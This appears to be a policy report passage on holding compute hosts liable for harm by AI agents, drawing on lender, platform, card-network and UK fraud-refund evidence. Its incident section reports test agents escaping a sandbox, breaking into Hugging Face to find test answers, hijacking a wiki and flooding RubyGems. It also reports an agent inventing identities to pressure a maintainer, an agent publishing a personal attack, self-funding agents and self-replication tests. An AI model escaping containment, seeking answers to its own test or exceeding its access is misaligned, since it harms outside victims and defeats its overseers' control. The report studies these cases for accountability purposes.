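The best-known warning concerns banks. US law sometimes made lenders pay to clean up pollution by companies they had financed. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that this could lead to more accidents, and *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont 1995) explains why. A liable lender charges more for its loans to cover the risk, which reduces the company's profit in years without an accident. An accident would bankrupt the company either way, so it now has less to lose from one and less reason to take care.

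The same could happen with agents. Say an operator will keep $3,000 if the agent behaves and nothing if it causes a disaster. Safeguards that cost $250 and reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points are worth $300 to the operator, so it buys them. If a liable host adds a $1,000 surcharge, the operator has only $2,000 left to protect. The safeguards are now worth only $200, so the operator skips them.

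Pitchford concludes that partial liability works better than either full liability or none. Boyer and Laffont object that the lender could look for wealthier owners, which would remove much of the problem. In their own model, full liability works best if the lender can see the company's profits and precautions. If profits are hidden, a fully liable lender finances too few projects, and partial liability can correct this.

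Some evidence from actual lenders goes against Pitchford's prediction. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a lender could be liable for pollution merely because it had the capacity to influence the borrower's environmental practices. Congress overrode this standard in 1996. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared factories in that court's region, where lenders' exposure fell most, with factories elsewhere. After the change, on-site pollution in the region rose by 13.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and factories were 17.54 per cent more likely to break environmental rules. Production didn't change. Pollution rose more at companies with heavy debts, over which lenders have more bargaining power. According to the paper's 2026 version, companies also cut their investment in reducing pollution by 14.7 per cent.

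It seems, then, that liable lenders had been pushing their borrowers to be careful, and that this mattered more than the effect of more expensive loans. Pitchford (2001), replying to comments on the original article, also accepted that a lender's bargaining power weakens the perverse effect. It is doubtful whether hosts resemble these lenders. A host has plenty of bargaining power because it can cut off a customer at once. But a bank with millions at stake in one factory can afford to inspect it, while a host that earns $100 from an operator can't afford much inspection. If the host simply charges everyone more, nothing offsets the perverse effect.

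Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds another way that platform liability can reduce care. When a platform shares the cost of compensating consumers, its sellers bear less of that cost and invest less in safety, so the platform in the model would choose no liability. Forcing it to accept some can help or hurt consumers. It is less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof, although the gains increase if the platform invests in screening such sellers. Residual liability should avoid some of this problem for hosts, because a solvent operator would still pay first and in full.

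### Honest customers turned away

A host that must pay for harm may refuse customers on mere suspicion. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani raised this problem for internet service providers in *Who is Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002). A provider liable for its subscribers' wrongs bears the full cost of a bad subscriber but receives only part of the value that good subscribers get from the service, so it has reason to exclude too many people.

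The host in the worked example receives all of that value, since it charges $100 for something worth $100. Suppose instead that competition leaves it a margin of $10, while customers' gains and the harm stay the same. If the host has to pay for all the harm, it expects to lose money on any customer with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. But excluding a customer benefits society only if that chance is above about 22 per cent. Customers between the two thresholds would lose access even though the expected benefit of serving them exceeds the expected harm.

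The host could instead charge suspicious-looking customers more, and the honest ones among them might pay. This works only if the host can set prices individually and customers will accept them. A small charity or a customer in a country with a reputation for fraud might go without hosting.

Hua and Spier reach nearly the opposite conclusion about screening mistakes. When their platform wrongly blocks safe customers, it loses revenue, which makes it less willing to screen, so the best level of liability stays the same or rises. The disagreement probably stems mainly from market power. Their platform captures the whole gain of its safe customers, so it loses a lot by excluding them, while Hamdani's provider captures only some of that gain. Competition among hosts therefore makes wrongful exclusion a greater concern. Hua and Spier likewise find that the best level of liability can be lower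 for competing platforms than for a monopoly.

### Strict liability or negligence

Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that strict liability and negligence both lead platforms to take the right precautions. But when a platform charges its customers and the victims are bystanders, it has more customers under negligence. Most compute hosts do charge their customers, and most victims of agents are bystanders.

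The difference comes from harm that good screening still misses. If a host catches half of the harmful customers in the worked example, the other half cause about $5 of expected harm per applicant. Under strict liability the host pays for most or all of this and is likely to pass some of it on in its prices. Under negligence a careful host pays nothing, so compute is cheaper and people run more agents than they would if the price included the harm. Whether that is bad depends on how the missed harm compares with the value of the useful work that higher prices would discourage.

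A negligence rule for hosts avoids the excessive screening in the worked example, because a host that has screened enough gains nothing by screening more. The rule is also less sensitive to the host's wealth, for the reason Shavell gives about operators.

Both advantages assume that courts know how much screening is enough. Under strict liability, a court has to know the harm, who caused it and what share the host should pay. Under negligence, it also has to judge a detection method that may be only a few months old. Hosts that fear a wrong ruling may exclude customers to be safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that errors by courts make litigation unpredictable, which discourages entry and innovation. Setting safety standards in advance can then be worthwhile. For hosts, these could be a published list of screening steps.

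### Where the models fit hosts badly

Hua and Spier assume that a blocked customer gains nothing elsewhere, so each block prevents harm. Suppose instead that four out of five blocked operators rent from another host and cause the same harm. The host charged $450 still gains $350 from each block, but society gains only $70. The host would pay for $200 of screening per blocked customer, and most of it would be wasted. Making every host liable would solve this within one country, but operators could still rent from hosts abroad.

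The victim also has to trace the harm to the host. If victims succeed half of the time, the expected charge falls from $450 to $225 unless courts double the damages. The theatre could probably find the address of the server that attacked it and trace that to the cloud host, but it might never learn which inference host ran the AI model. There may also be two hosts to charge, whereas the economic model has only one platform. If a court splits the $450 equally and each host earns $100 from the customer, each gains only $125 by blocking.

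Another assumption is that harmful customers know they are harmful. The user who wanted a place in a fitness class apparently did not expect the agent to hack anything. The threat of liability cannot scare away operators who don't know it applies to them, and screening for bad intentions won't find them.

The most serious difficulty is harm so large that it would bankrupt the host as well. A customer with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a $1 billion disaster creates an expected harm of $500. A host with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $25. It earns $100 from the customer and will not block them, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. It would need $900 million in assets before it treated the customer as the model recommends. Shavell describes a similar case, in which an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant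 that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could never pay for them.

Requiring hosts to hold more capital or insurance would let liability cover some of this harm. It would also drive out small hosts, including careful ones, and leave the business to a few large companies. Insurers would need to be able to judge a host's screening, or the insurance could make the host less careful. For disasters that no host could pay for, the stronger option is to require precautions that a regulator can check in advance, though their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the ways agents cause such harm.

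## Three AI agents of 2026 and the search for someone responsible

The economic models mostly assume that a victim can trace harm to somebody, but with AI agents that can be the hardest part. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, found agents inside its systems and did not know whose they were. In February an agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and its operator never gave a name. Early in 2026 a start-up offered to rent servers directly to agents without asking who was behind them. The cases differ in whether anyone could find the operator, whether the operator could pay, and what a compute host could have done.

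### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. The company had found an intruder in its production systems earlier that week and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It named no operator and didn't know which model the agents used, but thought it could be a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

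A fuller timeline followed in late July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base.

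The operator turned out to be OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They escaped, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, but the break-in did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

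OpenAI was slow to realise that the agents were its own. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found that account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

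Hugging Face therefore had no confirmed suspect until five days after its own announcement, when it and OpenAI compared evidence. It might have identified the source alone, since it had the server name. But a criminal would have tried not to leave such a clue and would not have contacted the victim. Until OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of an operator who is hiding.

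OpenAI had earlier warnings that could have helped it prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

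### A defendant who could pay

Once Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was responsible, it had a wealthy potential defendant. Its chief executive chose not to sue and instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done.

A public interest law group did sue, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", Lotz reported on 29 September (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

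*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and that a congressional subcommittee asked it for a briefing. OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by three investigators, one of them from another research group, Redwood Research. IST notes that this review addressed specific questions and was not a full inquiry into the causes.

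Ordinary penalties can reach OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence for gatekeeper liability, but it is better evidence for a duty to disclose. OpenAI came forward within about a day of finding that its agents were involved, but Hugging Face had already made the incident public. Other, less publicized incidents took much longer to trace.

### Incidents that took months to trace

In May 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid restrictions. Independent researchers found the edits in late August, and Seetharaman and Satter reported the incident on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known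 for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI said that it had disclosed relevant incidents and that this one had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

The researchers had several clues about who was running the agents. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Server logs also showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. A website's owner can identify the cloud host from an Azure address, but usually only the host can identify the customer who was using it. The wiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June. If Microsoft had been required to pass on complaints and make the customer respond, the moderator might have had an answer within days.

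Also in May, someone flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of suspicious packages. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users, and The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind the attack. Four months later, a group that included some of the wiki researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents.

Trade publications differed in how firmly they attributed the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, treated the attribution as confirmed, while Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, presented it as the researchers' belief. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers it very likely. For him, the strongest evidence is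 that the packages targeted similar files in similar ways to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had by then acknowledged as its own. Many packages also had "oai" in their names or author details, though anyone could have added it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the link to OpenAI became public | Who found the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From May 2026 | 4 September | Outside researchers |
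| RubyGems | May 2026 | About 12 September | Outside researchers |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible for the attack. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its records or knew about it and chose not to make contact. A duty to report incidents would address deliberate silence, but a company that can't find an attack in its records would first have to be required to keep usable logs and search them.

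Searching sometimes works. According to IST, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Volunteers also kept finding traces of agents around the web, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A teacher is much less likely than Hugging Face to have a forensic team or to notice that the visitors are agents.

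Liability can also discourage a company from searching its logs for more victims, since any it finds may bring claims. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine this kind of activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation of the incident, but the incentive exists whether or not they did.

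### What the hosts could have done

OpenAI trained the models, gave them their task and ran them on its own infrastructure, so it was the developer, operator and inference host. A rule requiring inference hosts to check their customers would have done nothing here, because there was no customer. A duty to supervise running agents would cover this kind of incident only if it applied to a company's own use of its models.

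The agents' plans could be read in the text that OpenAI's models produce as they reason. In one extract that OpenAI has published, an agent called its access to Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. OpenAI already had software that scans this text for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI made it after studying the attack and using what it learned to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call had let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

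The cloud hosts knew much less. The agents' outside base was a program that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had left open to the internet. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who confirmed that the agent had used the program and said that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. Checking the customer's identity would have given Modal the name of someone uninvolved in the attack. Modal might have helped by noticing that a program built for one purpose had started doing something different, or by warning the customer that strangers could run code on it.

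Agents used other people's accounts elsewhere too. In its first notice, updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that its agents had entered with credentials the account owners had left exposed online. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. They also used public web tools that needed no break-in. For all of these services, the customer on file was innocent or there was none, so identity checks would have offered very little protection. Checks on new customers might still matter for agents that have to open their own accounts.

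A host that waited for complaints would have been too slow. The agents took about 3,900 actions a day on average, according to Hugging Face's timeline. Once they could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of its servers. A cloud host that answered complaints within one working day would have met a reasonable commercial standard, but it would probably have missed the whole escalation, which took place over a weekend. A host that acts late can still help by preserving evidence before it closes an account. In this case, the logs on the Modal customer's machine let Hugging Face work out what had happened.

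The incident also showed how screening can hurt the people it should protect. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the companies running them blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. If liability made inference hosts stricter, more victims might be locked out in the same way unless hosts could approve them quickly. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such approval only afterwards.

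### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The second case did far less damage, but its operator was much better hidden. OpenClaw is free software that lets anyone run an AI agent on their own computer or a rented server, using any company's models. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally.

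The operator later described what had happened but stayed anonymous. They had used models from several providers and eventually deleted the server. Almost everything known about how closely they supervised the agent therefore comes from them, and they had an obvious interest in making the attack look like the agent's own idea. Without the instructions and logs, an outsider can't easily tell an unsupervised agent from one that somebody told to be nasty.

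Nobody knows whether this operator could pay damages. They may be solvent, but running one agent takes little money. The obstacle to a claim is anonymity, which a court might overcome by ordering companies to hand over identifying records. The cloud host, if there was one, may have a payment record, and so may each model provider. Those records could survive after the server was deleted, but not necessarily for long. A duty to identify customers and keep the records for a fixed period would have made this operator easier to find, and perhaps more careful from the start.

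It is harder to see how a host could have prevented the post. A cloud host would have seen very little. The inference hosts were better placed to notice it, but journalists, reviewers and angry customers ask for critical blog posts about named people every day. Several providers were involved, so one may have handled the rejected code and another the attack on the person who rejected it. Sharing information between them, as Tuch suggests for gatekeepers on a business deal, would mean passing customers' conversations among competitors. That seems out of proportion to a single blog post, which probably doesn't meet Kraakman's requirement of serious misconduct anyway. The easiest precaution was for the operator to read the post before it was published.

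The same behaviour could become more serious if agents used it deliberately and often. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on agents that had acted without permission during its own trials. IST considers the worst of these cases the most concerning incident of that summer. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who realised what was happening and refused. The institute found no resulting harm, and because it had run the trial itself, it could explain what the agent had done. If an anonymous OpenClaw user had been responsible, the maintainer would have had only the invented names to trace.

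### Conway Cloud and servers that agents can rent

In the matplotlib case, a person still had to obtain the computing power. Conway Cloud, which appeared in early 2026, was meant to remove that step. Its makers offered servers and access to AI models that software could buy for itself with stablecoins, without an identity check. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. The makers also released the Automaton, an agent with its own digital wallet. The agent stops if it runs out of money. They described it as able to earn money, pay for the computing it needs and make copies of itself.

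The makers published the Automaton's code, so a programmer can check that it has a wallet and can order a server. The code cannot show that an agent supports itself. That would take accounts showing that strangers paid for something the agent produced, that this income covered its costs, and that its creator was not secretly adding money to the wallet. The makers' description is not evidence of this, and an agent that spends its creator's money is an ordinary customer except in how it pays. It is also uncertain whether Conway Cloud still takes customers in late 2026.

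But an agent can outlive its operator without earning anything. If someone puts $600 in a wallet and the agent spends $10 a month on a server and $40 on model access, it can run for a year even if the person dies or forgets about it. There is no card for a bank to cancel, and no bill will reach a relative who might ask what it is for.

If such an agent attacked the theatre, the theatre could perhaps trace the server to Conway Cloud, which would have a wallet address but no name. Stablecoin transfers are usually visible on a public ledger, so an investigator could try to trace the payments. They might lead to an exchange that had checked the buyer's identity, or they might be traceable only as far as a mixer. The wallet might hold a few hundred dollars. The theatre would next pursue the start-up, which could be almost as judgment-proof as the agent.

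Prevention looks more promising than compensation here. A company in Conway's position can switch off a server as easily as any other cloud host can. It has chosen not to know its customers, and a rule that punished only hosts that knew about misconduct would reward that choice. This is a reason to impose a duty in advance rather than wait for harm. If a small host rents its machines from a larger one, or resells model access bought from a developer, those suppliers can also make customer checks a condition of doing business. The issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens held at a particular address, a power over the agent that the theatre does not have.

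Even a small host that serves unidentified agents can undermine stricter ones, especially as software can compare suppliers faster than a person can. But if it serves them openly, the authorities can easily find it, and websites can refuse traffic from its addresses. Honest customers might then leave, which would make the remaining traffic even more suspicious.

### Can agents obtain compute by themselves?

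Whether ownerless agents become common depends partly on whether agents can get servers and accounts without a person's help. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in RepliBench, a set of tasks published in April 2025 that covers the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computing power. When allowed ten attempts at a task, the best of the five models tested succeeded more than half of the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set themselves up in a way that would last.

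Identity checks helped stop the models, which taken alone is encouraging for anyone who wants hosts to require them. But a failure by an early 2025 model is weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, and the models that broke into Hugging Face came later still.

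The tests could also overstate the danger. They examine each ability separately, but a real agent would have to manage all of them in a row. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of six steps would complete the sequence about 5 per cent of the time if it had one try at each. If it could retry freely, its chances would be much better, so a host that limits repeated failed applications might help even if its identity check is imperfect.

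Evidence from outside these tests is mixed. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model needed a phone number to register an account, and IST reports that it tried and failed to get the money to pay for one. The small payment was an obstacle, but the model completed the registration by another route. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly avoided the problem by using accounts that people had already opened.

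An agent with a hidden operator can get past an identity check more easily because the operator can open the account, using their own documents or somebody else's, and then hand it over to the agent. Whether the check works against such operators depends on how well the host can spot a false identity and whether it notices when the account changes hands.

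## Card networks and banks as enforcers against online sellers and fraudsters

Banks and card networks have far longer experience than compute hosts with customers who hide their identity or their business. At first they policed these customers mainly through private contracts. A 2006 US statute then required them to block payments for illegal gambling, and since October 2024 British payment firms have had to repay victims of some frauds. The results suggest when gatekeepers stop misconduct and when they only displace it.

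### How a card payment reaches the seller

When someone buys counterfeit software online with a Visa card, the seller passes the card number and the price to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank sends a request over Visa's network to the buyer's bank, the issuing bank, which can see the seller's country and a code for its type of business. If the issuing bank approves the request, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it about a day later. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes these steps in a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods get paid.

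Visa controls sellers through the acquiring bank, which provides the merchant accounts they use to take card payments. When someone complains that a shop is selling illegal goods, Visa warns the bank that it may face a fine. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about cybercrime, the bank then investigates and can contest the complaint. If it doesn't contest the complaint, it has to prevent further sales of that kind or pay escalating fines. As a last resort, Visa can stop the bank from offering merchant accounts.

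The acquiring bank also has to refund buyers if the seller disappears. It therefore charges risky sellers 10 per cent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 per cent for an ordinary shop, and often withholds a tenth of their revenue for three to six months. A seller whose account closes after a complaint can lose all of the withheld money, so even sellers whom no court can reach risk a loss.

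### Three banks behind most of the spam trade

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the weakest point in the business of selling goods through spam email. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, followed the links to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and made purchases. Records from their card issuer identified the acquiring bank for 76 purchases. These went through only 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods.

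The percentage is based on spam volume, not sales value. It also depends on the assumption that shops of the same brand use the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

Other suppliers to the spam trade were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar and rent a server from a host that ignored complaints for as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account took at least five days, and sometimes weeks, to arrange through a middleman. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers had changed banks by then, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

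### What happened when brand owners complained

Card networks began using this power more aggressively in 2011. Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and allowed only banks with at least $100 million in equity to sign up new ones. Brand owners also agreed with the payment companies on a faster complaints procedure. A brand owner bought its own product from a suspect shop, and the network used the transaction to find the shop's merchant account and bank.

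McCoy and colleagues followed the effects of complaints on 40 affiliate programmes, which run online shops and pay spammers a commission. Twenty-five sold medicines and 15 sold software. Over two years the researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then checked what happened when they next bought from the same programme.

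| Result of the next purchase | Account disappeared without a complaint (185 accounts) | Account disappeared after a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Paid through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful purchase | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Sellers clearly lost their banks because of complaints, but nearly four in five were soon taking cards again. The share that stopped taking cards was barely higher than among sellers whose accounts had closed without a complaint. This comparison probably understates the effect of complaints, because many accounts in the first column may also have closed under pressure, after a bank became nervous or too many buyers demanded refunds. On the other hand, some sellers in the last row may still have been trading but refusing customers who looked like investigators.

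Purchases stopped after complaints for six of the 16 software accounts but only four of the 32 medicine accounts. These numbers are small, but messages from the sellers also suggest that software sales were disrupted. One software programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A member of a Russian-language forum declared that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

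McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how persistently companies complained. One large software company had complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them. Complaints about medicines were less complete, and the trade was larger and more profitable. Even so, a medicine seller forced to change banks could leave more than $1 million behind.

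Two software programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products and selling only counterfeits of other companies' products. Other sellers lied about what they sold. In 2010 about 90 per cent of the pharmacies' transactions carried the correct business code, but in the last two months of the study about 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

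Sellers also tried to keep investigators out. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for a scan of their identity card, after which one spammer complained that only about a tenth of orders went through. By 2016, rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers (McCoy, 2016). These defences also drove away genuine customers, so they were a partial success for the card networks.

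### Courts and the gambling statute

Card networks did most of this without a court requiring it. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Visa and MasterCard by Perfect 10, a publisher of erotic photographs. Perfect 10 had told the networks that certain websites were selling stolen copies of its pictures, but they kept processing the payments. Two of the three judges reasoned that processing payments made the infringement more profitable but did not help anyone copy or distribute the pictures, which the sites could do without taking cards. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that the sites could hardly run a business without being paid. A compute host would find the majority's argument harder to use, since an agent's break-in may run on the host's own machines.

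Visa did less well in *Fleites v. MindGeek*. Serena Fleites sued MindGeek, the owner of the pornography site Pornhub, over a sexual video made when she was 13, and sued Visa for processing the company's payments. She alleged that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from child abuse material and could have stopped the payments. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a conspiracy claim against Visa to proceed. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the decision did not establish that Visa had broken the law.

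The Pornhub case shows how much power card networks have over a business that depends on cards. In December 2020, days after a newspaper column about abuse on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard blocked their cards on the site. Pornhub then removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users. Performers who sold lawful videos through the site also lost card payments.

Many gambling sites took bets from Americans but operated abroad, where US prosecutors could not easily reach them. In 2006, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. The Act also told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring payment companies to have policies reasonably designed to identify and block those payments.

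The statute protects a bank that blocks a payment it reasonably believes is illegal. Banks therefore risk little by blocking too many payments, and doing so helps them avoid a penalty for blocking too few. After New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013, banks kept declining many lawful card payments, partly because the usual business code did not distinguish licensed sites from illegal ones.

PartyGaming, a large poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the US market as soon as the act became law, but some privately owned rivals stayed. In April 2011 prosecutors charged people behind three of them, including PokerStars, with bank fraud, alleging that the companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery from invented online shops. The duty on banks had driven out a company with shareholders and a reputation to protect, but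 it took the prosecution of named people to force the others out, which is impossible when nobody knows who the operator is.

### Making British banks repay victims

The British rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's payment firm has had to refund up to £85,000, and it can recover half from the firm that received the money. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund a victim who was too careless. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country requires such refunds.

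The receiving firm is the closest parallel to a compute host. Its customer is the fraudster, or a "mule" who passes the money on, and it has no relationship with the victim. Before the rule, some firms refunded their own defrauded customers under a voluntary code, but receiving firms stood to lose much less.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year with 2023. It estimates that the value of these scams on Faster Payments, the UK's main instant-payment system, fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23 per cent, and some firms made none.

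The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year also tend to improve in the next, even without a new rule. But interviews support the view that the rule mattered. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment", which included closer monitoring of incoming money and software that held risky payments for checks. Firms that had followed the code mostly described smaller improvements, except in their controls on incoming money, where the rule had changed their incentives too.

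The headline figures for the same period seem to contradict this. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, shows that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. But UK Finance dates a fraud by when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take a year or more to realise what has happened, so many of the 2025 cases probably began before the rule. When investment scams are excluded and both datasets are arranged by claim date, the trends are similar. UK Finance replies that counting by transaction date gives an incomplete picture because the scams that take longest to discover are not yet in the data. It is too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

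Refund rates for fraud victims depend on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026. Frontier Economics also counts ineligible domestic claims and finds that the rate rose from 54 to 65 per cent. On UK Finance's wider definition, which also covers businesses and payments abroad, victims got back about 61 per cent of their losses in 2025.

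Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration. Frontier Economics subtracts this from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit could disappear if the rule pushed fraud into payments to foreign accounts, which it does not cover. Losses from those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, the net fall in fraud would be only £34 million, less than firms spent. Nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused, and the two sets of figures use different dates. Frontier Economics also expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger.

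Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although that growth had begun before the rule. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in fraud between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme also doesn't cover, so criminals seem to be exploiting at least some of the gaps.

The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that guaranteed refunds have made people reckless or driven payment firms out of business, the two outcomes critics had predicted. One reason people did not become reckless may be that only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. Most firms' refund costs either fell or rose by less than half a per cent of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6 per cent of revenue.

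Banks complain that they alone must pay for frauds that mostly start elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of these frauds begin online and another 17 per cent through phone networks. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute, since they can profit from the services that criminals use. The Payment Systems Regulator scheduled a consultation on changes to the scheme for December 2026. A cloud host made to pay for an agent's attack could similarly argue that the model's developer should contribute.

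### Lawful customers who lost service

UK Finance's members stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder had not approved) in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. The harm to honest customers is harder to establish. Frontier Economics found that the refund rule had led to more delays and checks, mainly for payments and customers that firms considered risky, but did not count the honest payments that firms delayed or refused.

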